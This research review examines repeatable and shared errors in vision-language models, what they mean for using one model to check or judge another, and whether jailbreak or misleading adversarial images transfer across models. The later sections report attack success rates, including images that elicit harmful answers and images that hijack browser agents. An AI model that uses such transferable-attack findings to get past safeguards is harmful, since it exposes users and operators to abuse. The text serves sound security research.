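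These averages combine very different results from individual models. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.9% to 55.7% on vision questions, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. There are only 51 vision families, so some of this difference is noise.

Reasoning mainly seems to remove occasional errors. With more reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 (the share of questions it answered correctly in all four attempts) rose from 90.7% to 97.5% over the whole test, but its pass@4 (the share it answered correctly at least once) stayed at 97.9%. The model became consistent on almost all the questions it had sometimes got wrong, but still failed those it had always got wrong.

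### Constant failures and occasional ones

Kelly and colleagues find that, averaged across models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 (the distance from 100%) comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. The rest comes from questions that it got wrong in one to five runs.

For most of the models, questions that they always get wrong probably account for more than half of all wrong answers. The score understates this share because it gives occasional failures more weight per wrong answer. If a model gets everything else in a family right, failing a question in one of six runs lowers the family's score by two-thirds, and failing it in all six lowers the score to zero. A constant failure therefore involves six times as many wrong answers as a single failure but lowers the score only 1.5 times as much.

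*Chartographer* (2026) ran a related test of five GPT models on families of chart questions, each with an original question and ten variants. A model failed a family if it answered the original correctly but got at least one variant wrong. Two further runs reproduced 216 of the 321 initial failures, or 67%. The reproduction rate ranged from 53% for GPT-4o to 76.5% for GPT-5.4.

That is weaker evidence of repetition than it looks, because a different variant could fail each time. If a model had an independent 10% chance of error on each variant, it would get at least one of the ten wrong 65% of the time, and would do so in both extra runs 42% of the time. The result shows that these models are unreliable on small changes to a chart, but it is less informative about whether they fail on the same chart again.

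### Does failing one variant predict failing the others?

A model that fails a question because it lacks a skill, such as judging which object is in front of another, should tend to fail the other questions in the family too. Kelly and colleagues compared each model's family pass^4 with (pass^4)⁴, the value expected if failures on the four questions were unrelated. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the expected value is 77.4% and the actual score is 80.5%. Across the 12 best models, the actual score is only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the expected one. The correlation within families is between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that a model either passes or fails a whole family.

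Kelly and colleagues also note that most families with any failure have only one failed question (61% to 85% of them among the 12 best models). Chance partly explains this, because accurate models seldom fail two questions in a family of four. If each question independently had a 7% chance of failing at least once, 89% of the families with a failure would have only one failed question. The actual share is somewhat lower, which fits a weak connection between the questions but not a strong one.

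Different models often fail on the same question in a family, which is why the question with the most failures accounts for 61% of them instead of the 43% expected by chance. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, one question accounted for at least half of the failed runs. In the most extreme case, a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one question, and 78 of the 108 runs on it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 runs on the other three questions were wrong.

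A model with no grasp of spatial relations would not do so well on those three questions, so something in the remaining picture or question must be misleading most of the models. Much of what this test finds therefore looks more like narrow, repeatable weak spots than missing abilities. One example is objects that overlap or are partly hidden, such as keys bunched on a ring. They play a part in 16% of the failures the judge examined, and those failures are concentrated in 53 questions.

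People answered only the original questions, so nobody knows whether they would also find some of the variants harder. Wrong reference answers are unlikely to explain much, because the AI judge rated only 3% of the models' wrong answers as possibly right. The selection of questions is a bigger concern. Each variant had to mislead a model by itself, which favours pictures with their own particular difficulty. This may have weakened the connection within families, and an unfiltered set of variants could show a stronger one.

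A constant failure can also depend on how the task is set up. In the home-video test, a later version of the system first listed the events in each clip in a table and then reached a verdict. After that change, there was no longer any clip that the model wrongly flagged in every run, although it missed five clips of autistic children every time.

### Following a line

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition with a single visual task. Each image shows a spiral line with eight dots of different colours along it, and the model has to start at one end and list the colours in order. The line never crosses itself, and its length stays the same. Only the number of turns changes, which makes neighbouring parts of the line closer together in some images than in others. The study tested each of six models three times on 100 images at each of three spacings.

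Ten human volunteers, with 20 seconds per image, were right every time at the widest spacing and 98.6% of the time at the tightest. Between the same spacings, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, and Kimi K3's from 91.3% to 8.7%. At the tightest spacing, most of the models usually made the same kind of mistake. They followed the line for a while, then jumped outward to a dot on the next turn of the spiral. Qwen3-VL-235B did this on about 80 of 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the six models, rarely did this and mostly made other kinds of mistakes.

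Further experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed that nearby lines, rather than clutter in general, cause the failures. The model correctly followed a straight line with four dots at least 98% of the time when coloured shapes or loose dots surrounded the line, but only 28% of the time when the same loose dots were joined into two parallel lines. Low image resolution is also an unlikely explanation, because doubling the resolution of the tightest spirals improved the six main models by at most 7 points.

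Hong and colleagues checked whether errors repeated by calculating Cohen's kappa, which measures how much runs of the same model agree beyond what the model's accuracy predicts. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and they conclude that the failures are largely systematic.

These figures combine all three spacings, though, which in itself raises kappa. A model that usually succeeds on loose spirals and fails on tight ones will tend to get the same images right and wrong each time, even if its errors within each group are random. The accuracies at the three spacings show how much of the agreement this explains. In the table, "kappa from spacing alone" is what kappa would be if all images with the same spacing were equally hard for the model.

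| Model | Accuracy at wide, medium and tight spacing | Kappa between runs | Kappa from spacing alone | Same wrong sequence when two runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 87%, 13%, 1% | 0.96 | 0.64 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81%, 14%, 0% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44%, 0%, 0% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95%, 69%, 20% | 0.78 | 0.40 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96%, 91%, 48% | 0.65 | 0.27 | 56.6% |
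| Kimi K3 | 91%, 50%, 9% | 0.64 | 0.46 | 41.7% |

Every model's answers agree with each other more than the spacing explains, so the particular image also matters. This excess agreement is smallest for Kimi K3, at 0.18, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.53.

The last column is further evidence of repetition. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so two random answers would almost never match. Comparing the runs with random answers overstates how surprising the matches are, because a model that tends to jump outward at a certain point has only a few likely wrong answers, but that tendency is itself a repeatable failure.

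### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to variation between runs, while Hong and colleagues find that failures are mostly systematic. Much of the disagreement comes from their metrics, because family pass^4 gives a lot of weight to occasional slips and kappa does not.

The scores in *Humanity's First Exam* are also enough to estimate kappa for its models, because pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 together narrowly limit how often two runs can both fail on a question. Kappa is about 0.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.8 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 0.95 for GPT-6.2 Astra, almost the same range as in the spiral test. In both tests, a model that fails once on an input will usually fail on it again.

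Kelly and colleagues ran each model at the highest reasoning effort they tested, whereas the main spiral results come from models answering without extended reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, long reasoning generally made answers more consistent. On spirals, GPT-5.4 gained 55.5 points at the tightest spacing when it could reason first, so it had been repeatedly failing at something it could often do. Most of the other models gained little.

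The studies differ on how broad the failures are, probably because of how the questions were designed. The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* are meant to be equally difficult, and the best models can handle most of them, so the remaining failures are scattered and specific. Hong and colleagues made one task steadily harder until it was beyond most of the models. A model may follow a line well in loose spirals but fail in tight ones. Its failures depend on the details of each image when the task is near the limit of its ability, and it fails on nearly everything well past that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, failed in all three runs on all 200 images with medium or tight spacing.

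## Whether different models fail on the same inputs

A model that fails on a picture once will usually fail on it again, but other models may interpret the same picture correctly. Few studies have compared the errors of different multimodal models question by question. Most of the evidence comes from text-only tests and may not apply to images.

### Three models on everyday photographs

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. They used 17,056 questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday photographs that often requires some general knowledge. They tested GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, small, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as failed only if all three answers were wrong. For each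 pair of models, the Jaccard overlap was between 0.32 and 0.37, meaning that both models failed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them failed.

The overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model is wrong. On a separate set of 1,145 A-OKVQA questions, Claude was wrong 21.8% of the time on a single try, Gemini 17.1% and GPT-5 Nano 15.6%. If errors at these rates were independent, the overlap would be 0.09 to 0.11. The models fail three times in a row somewhat less often, which lowers the expected overlap to between 0.07 and 0.10. The observed overlap is at least three times the overlap expected by chance and corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.4.

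When the three models answered the 1,145 questions a second time, they repeated 84% to 94% of their errors. The correlation between the errors in a model's two runs was 0.84 to 0.89, within the range Hong and colleagues found for repeated runs on spirals. Errors correlate about half as strongly between two different models as between two runs of the same model.

The share of the 17,056 questions that all three models answered correctly was about 71%. It would be 55% if the models made errors independently at the rates above.

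### Whether the models make the same kind of mistake

Hou and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers into 12 types, such as miscounting, misreading text in the picture and lacking the necessary knowledge. When two models failed the same question, GPT-5 gave their errors the same label 71% to 76% of the time.

If all 12 labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 8%. A few common labels would raise it a good deal. For example, if one label covered half of the errors and three others covered 20%, 15% and 15%, two unrelated errors would match 34% of the time. To reach 71% by chance, a single label would have to cover at least 82% of the errors. That seems unlikely, because a program that Hou and colleagues trained to predict the label was right only 50% to 66% of the time, and always guessing such a common label would have done better. (The training did give extra weight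 to rare labels, so this is not conclusive.)

A fairer baseline would take the question into account. If two models give wrong answers to "How many birds are there?", both errors will probably be labeled miscounting, even if one model missed a bird in the shade and the other mistook a leaf for a bird. GPT-5 also received the same official answer and explanation each time, which makes matching labels more likely. The prediction program had no access to the three models' answers, yet its top two guesses included the right label 73% to 78% of the time. The high agreement therefore mostly reflects the kinds of question that the models fail, and is weak evidence that they fail for the same internal reason.

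### Choosing the same wrong option

A stricter test is whether two models choose the same wrong option. Hou and colleagues provide data for this test, though they collected it for another purpose. They had trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba to write hints for the other three models, and they wanted to check that the hints did not give away the Qwen model's own answers. So they recorded how the three models responded, without hints, to the questions that the Qwen model got wrong. The table gives the ranges across the three models, with the last two columns calculated from the published percentages.

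| Test | Error rate on all questions | Error rate where Qwen is wrong | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Error correlation with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (everyday photographs) | 16–22% | 37–43% | 60–65% | 0.28–0.33 |
| VCR (film stills) | 37–38% | 65–72% | 64–74% | 0.42–0.50 |
| Visual7W (questions about photographs) | 20–28% | 46–58% | 67–69% | 0.35–0.36 |
| RealWorldQA (mostly driving scenes) | 30–37% | 59–60% | 70–75% | 0.33–0.45 |

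The correlations are positive for every model on every test, and close to the 0.4 from the main comparison. When both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong option about two-thirds of the time. Random choice would give one-third, or more on RealWorldQA, where some questions have fewer options. The Qwen model is an unusual fourth model because it was trained to anticipate the other three models' mistakes, which may have affected which questions it got wrong itself.

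Models can give the same wrong answer to a question about a picture without making the same visual error. The wording alone makes some options more plausible, and models that rely on it will tend to make the same guess. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six questions on which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, although their answers hardly depended on the relevant part of the image. The study selected these six because they show this pattern, so they do not indicate how common it is. Without seeing the pictures, the three models still answered 49% to 51% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

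### Shared weaknesses by category

Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *AMVICC*, compared more models, but by category instead of by question. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 300 questions from MMVP, a benchmark built from pairs of similar-looking pictures, and sorted the questions into nine categories. A model counted as failing a category if it got less than 80% of its questions right.

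| Category | Questions | Models below 80% (of 11) | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 24 | 9 | 50%, 96% |
| Position and relations | 32 | 9 | 50%, 91% |
| Viewpoint | 18 | 7 | 56%, 100% |
| State and condition | 54 | 6 | 63%, 89% |
| Orientation and direction | 30 | 6 | 40%, 90% |
| Structure | 30 | 4 | 73%, 97% |
| Text | 14 | 4 | 64%, 93% |
| Colour and appearance | 28 | 1 | 68%, 96% |
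| Presence of a feature | 70 | 0 | 83%, 97% |

Nearly all the models scored below the 80% cut-off on counting and spatial position, but the cut-off exaggerates how widespread these weaknesses are. Four of the nine models that failed at counting got 19 of 24 answers right, one short of passing. Comparing each model's score in a category with its own average avoids this problem. Ten of the 11 models did worse than their average on position, and all 11 did better than their average on whether a feature is present. The models therefore seem to do worse in the same categories, although the position questions in this test may simply be harder than the others.

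These results do not show that the models fail on the same pictures. Two models that each miss five of the 24 counting questions might miss the same five or have no misses in common. If their errors were independent, the models would have about one in common.

Other weaknesses were specific to one model. Only Grok 4 fell below 80% on colour. Llama 3.2 90B stayed above 80% in all nine categories, including the two that most of the others failed. Models from the same developer could also differ. On viewpoint, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got 17 of 18 questions right and its Claude Sonnet 4 got only 10. Sonnet answered both questions correctly in one of the nine pairs of pictures and only one question correctly in each of the other eight, as would happen if it gave the same answer to both pictures in those pairs. The exact gap is uncertain with only 18 questions, but Sonnet clearly had more difficulty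 with viewpoint than Opus.

### What text-only tests add

Text-only studies cover far more models, so they can examine which pairs share the most errors. Kim and colleagues found that two wrong models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this agreement varied with the models' accuracy and origins. In their set of 71 models, agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when both came from the same company. Origins mattered more in their other set, of 349 open models, where a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6, compared with 5 points for accuracy.

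Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, adapts Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. It is calculated from the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. If one model is split 51 to 49 between two options and the other 49 to 51, their observed agreement is almost the same as if their splits were identical, even though their top choices differ. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

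That last assumption makes CAPA too high when some wrong options are more tempting than others. It could also help explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, and good models tend to give the true answer to those questions. Those questions would make up 6% of the apparent errors for a model that scores 50%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%. Accurate models would then agree on more of their apparent errors, even if they were no more alike in any other way.

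Tieman and Markou reduce this problem with a baseline for chance agreement. They studied 38 language models on ten tests and used the models' replies to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts to predict which pairs would share wrong answers. For each pair, they measured how well the two models' replies compress together, which reflects how much structure the texts share beyond their length and the characters they use. Pairs whose replies had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

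### Models from the same family

If models from one developer fail together more often than models from different developers, choosing a checker from another company should help. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true. The main results come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, rather than from the models' written answers.

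With one type of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but joint failures were almost as common. With another type, the correlation was 0.35 across families and 0.42 within them, but both models in a pair accepted slightly more of the same false statements when they came from different families (8.9%) than when they came from the same one (8.4%).

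Two of the five families contained a single model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the correlation was still lower between families than within them, at 0.30 compared with 0.36 for the first probe and 0.38 compared with 0.42 for the second. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although there were far fewer pairs to compare.

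The rate of joint failure varied much more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, than between the family averages. Family matters so little because both models in a pair are often wrong, so about half of the joint failures would occur even if their errors were independent.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 vision-language models on VQAv2, a large test of questions about photographs. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. The paper attributes this to correlated errors within model families, since five of the 17 models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family. But five models are not a majority of 17, so models from other families must have been wrong on those questions too.

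### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

The models' failures on A-OKVQA could overlap just because some questions are hard, even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose 36% of the questions are hard, each model independently gets half of these wrong, and no model ever fails the rest. Each model then has an error rate of 18%, which matches the actual average for the three models. The Jaccard overlap between any two models is 0.33, within the observed range, and all three models are right on 69% of the questions, close to the actual 71%.

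Wrong answer keys could have a similar effect. If about 8% of the official answers were wrong and every model "failed" those questions, that would be enough to explain the shared failures. That much error is possible. Three stronger models, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, all score between 90% and 92% on the 1,145 A-OKVQA questions, about what very accurate models would score if 8% of the key were wrong. Some official answers are also debatable. One question asks whether a man is riding a tractor, bike, plane or car. The official answer is "tractor", but GPT-5 Nano took the vehicle for a quad bike and answered "bike". It later described the vehicle as having handlebars.

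The hints that Hou and colleagues tested are some evidence against this explanation. They point the model to a relevant part of the picture and are not supposed to reveal the answer. On A-OKVQA, they corrected 46% to 62% of the three models' errors, while simply asking again corrected 6% to 16%. The models could therefore reach many of the official answers once they were directed to the relevant part of the picture. However, training rewarded the Qwen model for hints that led to the official answer, so it may have learned to lead models to faulty answers as well. After a hint, GPT-5 Nano changed its answer to "tractor". The hints still corrected 23% to 45% of errors on the three tests that the Qwen model had not trained on, where it could not have learned the answer key's faults.

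Models also fail on the same inputs in tests with fewer labelling mistakes, including the audited questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. In the text-only study by Gorbett and colleagues, the models' yes-or-no answers had an error correlation of 0.28 on a set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on the set with the most. If wrong labels were the main cause of the shared failures, the correlation should be higher on the set with the most mistakes.

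The questions alone explain even less well why some pairs of models share more errors than others. A hard or mislabelled question affects every pair that answers it, so it doesn't explain why two models from one company would share more errors than two equally accurate models from different companies. Yet Kim and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues found such differences, and Tieman and Markou could partly predict them from unrelated text. Jo and colleagues found that difficulty explained much of the correlation, but they also saw models cluster by developer. Difficulty probably explains much of the overlap in errors, and similarities between particular models probably explain some of the rest. There is good evidence of overlap for images, but no image study has yet separated these two causes as carefully as the text studies have.

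### Using one model to check another

The simplest way to check a model's answer is to ask a second model the same question and trust the answer if the two agree. If Claude 4.5 Haiku checks the small Qwen model this way on A-OKVQA, the figures from Hou and colleagues imply that the two agree on about 72% of the questions and that about 9% of the agreed answers are wrong. The check is useful, since each model alone is wrong about 22% of the time. But if their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random, less than 3% of the agreed answers would be wrong. On the film stills in VCR, about 23% of the agreed answers are wrong, compared with the 10% expected under the same assumptions.

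The checker misses an error when it makes the same mistake. When the Qwen model was wrong on A-OKVQA, each of the three models chose the same wrong option 23% to 28% of the time, so disagreement would expose about three-quarters of the Qwen model's errors. On VCR, it would expose only 51% to 56%. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, where the only choices were true and false, the second model exposed on average about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

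Shared errors also distort the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. This effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge also gives too little credit to models more accurate than itself, because it marks their right answers wrong when its own answer is mistaken. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in that study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

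Adding more models to a vote does not necessarily solve the problem. For the 17 models in *Hidden Clones*, a vote that took account of the models' confidence was right on 86.7% of the questions, barely better than the best single model at 86.3%. At least one model was right on 95.1%, so the vote failed to pick an available correct answer on 8.4% of the questions. In a text-only test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, partly because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors are not the only reason, because voting also does worse than the best model when most of the voters are much weaker.

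*Diversity Matters* (2026) found that voting generally helped vision-language models more when their predictions depended less on one another. The exception was MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems on which the models averaged about 30%. There the relationship was weak or reversed, possibly because the models were often guessing.

Choosing a checker from another developer is thus only a rough way to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring the candidates' accuracy and joint errors on material similar to what they will be used on. If no such material has been labelled, Tieman and Markou's method is a partial substitute, since it needs only the models' replies to unrelated prompts. They used it to select groups of five language models, which gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than random groups of equal ability.

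## Whether an image built to mislead one model works on others

The errors that models share on ordinary photographs do not show whether one deliberately altered picture could mislead many of them. Two properties determine how useful a jailbreak image is. One is universality, which means that it works for many different requests to one model. The other is transfer to other models. Both are gains over what a model does anyway. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, let *J*(*q*, *y*) equal 1 if the answer *y* does what the harmful request *q* asks, and 0 if it does not. In that notation, the gain from an image *x* on a model *M* is

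*G*(*M*) = average over *q* of [*J*(*q*, *M*(*x*, *q*)) − *J*(*q*, *M*(*x*₀, *q*))]

where *x*₀ is an unaltered image or no image at all. The image is universal if *G* is large on the model the attacker used, for requests that played no part in building it. It transfers if *G* is also large on other models.

An attack that works for many requests on one model can fail on others. Cui and colleagues tested a 2024 attack that combines one image with added text. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the model they had built it on, the attack raised the share of harmful answers from 18% to 98% over 315 requests. On five other open models, it lowered the average share from 41% to 20%. In contrast, a picture containing readable instructions may work on several models, but the attacker needs a new picture for each request.

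### Why researchers expected transfer

Researchers had long known that adversarial images transfer between image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) showed this again with ten classifiers of the same design, each trained from a different random start. Pixel changes that fooled some of the classifiers also fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often.

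Some text attacks transfer as well. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open language models to find strings of text that also drew harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although Meade and colleagues later disputed how general such strings are. By then researchers had jailbroken several open multimodal models with altered images, and those images seemed likely to transfer too.

### The large negative result of 2024

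Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images built to jailbreak one model work on others, using more than 40 open models. Most belonged to Prismatic, a set of research models that combine various vision encoders and language models. They added 18 of their own, pairing six newer language models with three choices of encoder. This let them compare models that shared one component but differed in another. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers on whether they were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim. The researchers always compared the results for an altered image with those for the same image before alteration.

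The first attacks targeted 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it targeted, and none transferred to any other. It made no difference whether two models had the same encoder or the same language model, or whether the language model had received safety training.

They then built images to work on eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke every model in its group, even on requests held back for testing, but no models outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and continuing for much longer did not make the images work on other models.

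Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that their images may have failed to transfer because there are so many possible images. The text strings that transferred between language models could take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ forms, while an image of the size they used can take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. It may therefore be easy to find an image that works on eight particular models and no others. If so, the result depended partly on how they searched. They do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible, and they write that a different search might have given significantly different results.

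Rando and colleagues independently reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks did not transfer between Chameleon models, which combine images and text differently from the Prismatic models.

An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues claimed that such images do transfer to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the paper gave no success rates for the target models without the altered image, and that its figure for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to what they measured in their own models without an attack. They also gave LLaVA a request that the paper had used to illustrate strong transfer, this time with no image, and got nearly the same answer.

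### Transfer between near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues found that images transferred between models that were similar enough. They used four models that started out identical and differed only in that three had received additional training data. An image built using the model without the additional data raised the other three models' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model scored about 87.5%. If it also started near 15%, the other models' scores rose by between a third and three-fifths as much.

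Further training weakened the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data worked best on versions that had trained for another quarter or half of a pass. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

The image did not transfer at all to a model made from the same parts but trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together. This is surprising if one expects models with the same parts to behave similarly.

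Schaeffer and colleagues also built images on one, two or eight models closely similar to each target, and transfer improved as the number grew. With eight, the target's score came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, with no transfer even from eight. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model, but many open models are slight modifications of a published one.

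### Later attacks on what models say they see

These negative results concerned attempts to elicit harmful answers. There was evidence before 2024 that images built to make one model misdescribe them could also mislead others. In 2023, Dong and colleagues used open encoders to build images that misled four commercial chatbots.

Newer attacks try to make a model describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compared eight attacks on six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the model's descriptions of the altered image and the chosen picture as more than 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. Four older attacks succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. An attack from 2025 succeeded 23% to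 49% of the time. Their own attack succeeded least often on GPT-5.4 (45%) and most often on Claude Opus 4.6 (77%). Letting three of the models reason before answering changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points.

The attack by Dong and colleagues, one of the four older ones, now scored 0% on all six models. Dong and colleagues had counted any wrong description as a success, while Yuan and colleagues required a match with the chosen picture, so the 0% does not mean that commercial models have become immune to the attack.

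The four older attacks scored near zero on the commercial models, which suggests that chance matches are rare there. But they scored 9% to 16% on Google's open Gemma 3, so some of the newest attack's 28% on that model may be matches that would have occurred anyway.

Other studies also report transfer to commercial models:

- *DarkLLM* (2026) reran the 2025 attack and measured success rates of 65% on GPT-4o, 66% on GPT-4.1, 34% on GPT-5-mini, 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash.
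- In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), altering both a picture and its caption led two small GPT-4.1 models to misjudge whether they matched about 69% of the time, and two small GPT-5 models 33% and 47% of the time.
- *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe as a dog.
- *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) has similar examples, including an altered picture of a camera that most of the models describe as a city street, though they disagree about where it is and what is in it.

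The last two examples show that a single image can mislead models from three developers. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

Altered images can also influence a model's judgements and actions. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), figures altered to mislead one open model raised the scores that other open models gave to scientific papers. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested whether altered pictures could make models that operate a web browser click on the attacker's listing. It included only tasks in which the model chose a different listing when the picture was unaltered.

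The pictures worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the model they were built on, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on models of a different design. A picture built on Phi-3 Vision, for instance, succeeded 88% of the time on Phi-3.5 Vision and 4.5% on LLaVA 1.5. Even on the unrelated models, the pictures raised the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's command. Success rates alone don't show this partial transfer because the rise was usually too small to change what the model did.

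### Later attacks that produce harmful answers

Cui and colleagues reported the clearest case of a jailbreak image that is both universal and transferable. They built one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models with AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 52% of the time, compared with 6% without an attack. The increase was smaller on two other sets of requests, at 30 and 23 percentage points, partly because the models answered more of those requests without an attack. LLaVA 1.6, for example, gave harmful answers to 88% of one set with the image and 80% without it.

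Part of the gain on AdvBench came from the wording of the request, which the attack changes along with the image. Cui and colleagues tested the new wording without the image on four of the five models. On average, the rate was about 6% with no attack, 25% with the new wording alone and 58% with both. The image accounts for a little more than 30 of the 52 points. On one of the other sets, the new wording made no difference on average.

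The evidence for commercial models is weaker. The average rate rose from 20% to 32% on three small models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Cui and colleagues did not test the wording alone on these models, so the image may not account for all of the rise. The percentages also fit a test of only about 50 requests per model. With so few requests, the rise on any one model could be chance, although the rate rose by a similar amount on all three. In a separate test within Alibaba's Qwen family, transfer was generally weaker to larger models, so larger commercial models may also be harder to mislead this way.

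*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates on newer models. Images built with Qwen3-VL-8B produced harmful answers 70% of the time on the open model InternVL3.5 and 79% on Gemma 3, also open, while plain text requests succeeded about 5% of the time on these models. On the commercial models GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 42% and 47%. The attack had also learned from the target models' own responses, so this is not transfer in the strict sense. That may have made little difference on the open models, since an earlier attack that lacks this step, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, reached 66% and 75%. The paper gives no such comparison for the commercial models.

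The open targets are also partly related to the source, through InternVL3.5's Qwen3 language model and Gemma 3's SigLIP-style encoder.

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 52.8% success rate on commercial models for a combination of text and image attacks, so the figure doesn't show how much the images contributed.

### What a failure to transfer shows

The negative results of 2024 and the later positive ones conflict less than they appear to. Many of the high success rates on commercial models are for attacks that change how the model describes an image, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not study. A model that misreads an image will misdescribe it just by doing its usual job, but to give a harmful answer it also has to act against its safety training. An image that makes Claude describe a panda as a dog is therefore not evidence that any image will make Claude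 help with a crime.

Findings on harmful answers still conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences between the attacks. Cui and colleagues tested the 2024 attack mentioned earlier and their own attack on the same models with the same requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers on AdvBench.

| Model | No attack | 2024 attack | Attack by Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
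| Qwen2-VL-7B (used to build both) | 0.4% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 0.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 2.7% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 21.4% | 16.4% | 92.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4% | 2.1% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 4.4% | 30.0% |

The two attacks are about equally strong on the model used to build them. A researcher who had tried only the older one would have concluded that these models do not share the weakness. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of attacks on descriptions, success rates on one set of commercial models also varied with the attack, from 0% to 77%.

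A failed transfer is informative only if the attack worked on the model it was built on. Cui and colleagues also tested the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues, which did not transfer on AdvBench. But Cui and colleagues' version produced harmful answers only 0.4% of the time on the model they built it on, the same as with no attack, so there was no effect to transfer. The experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues do not have this problem, because every image worked on the model or models it was meant for.

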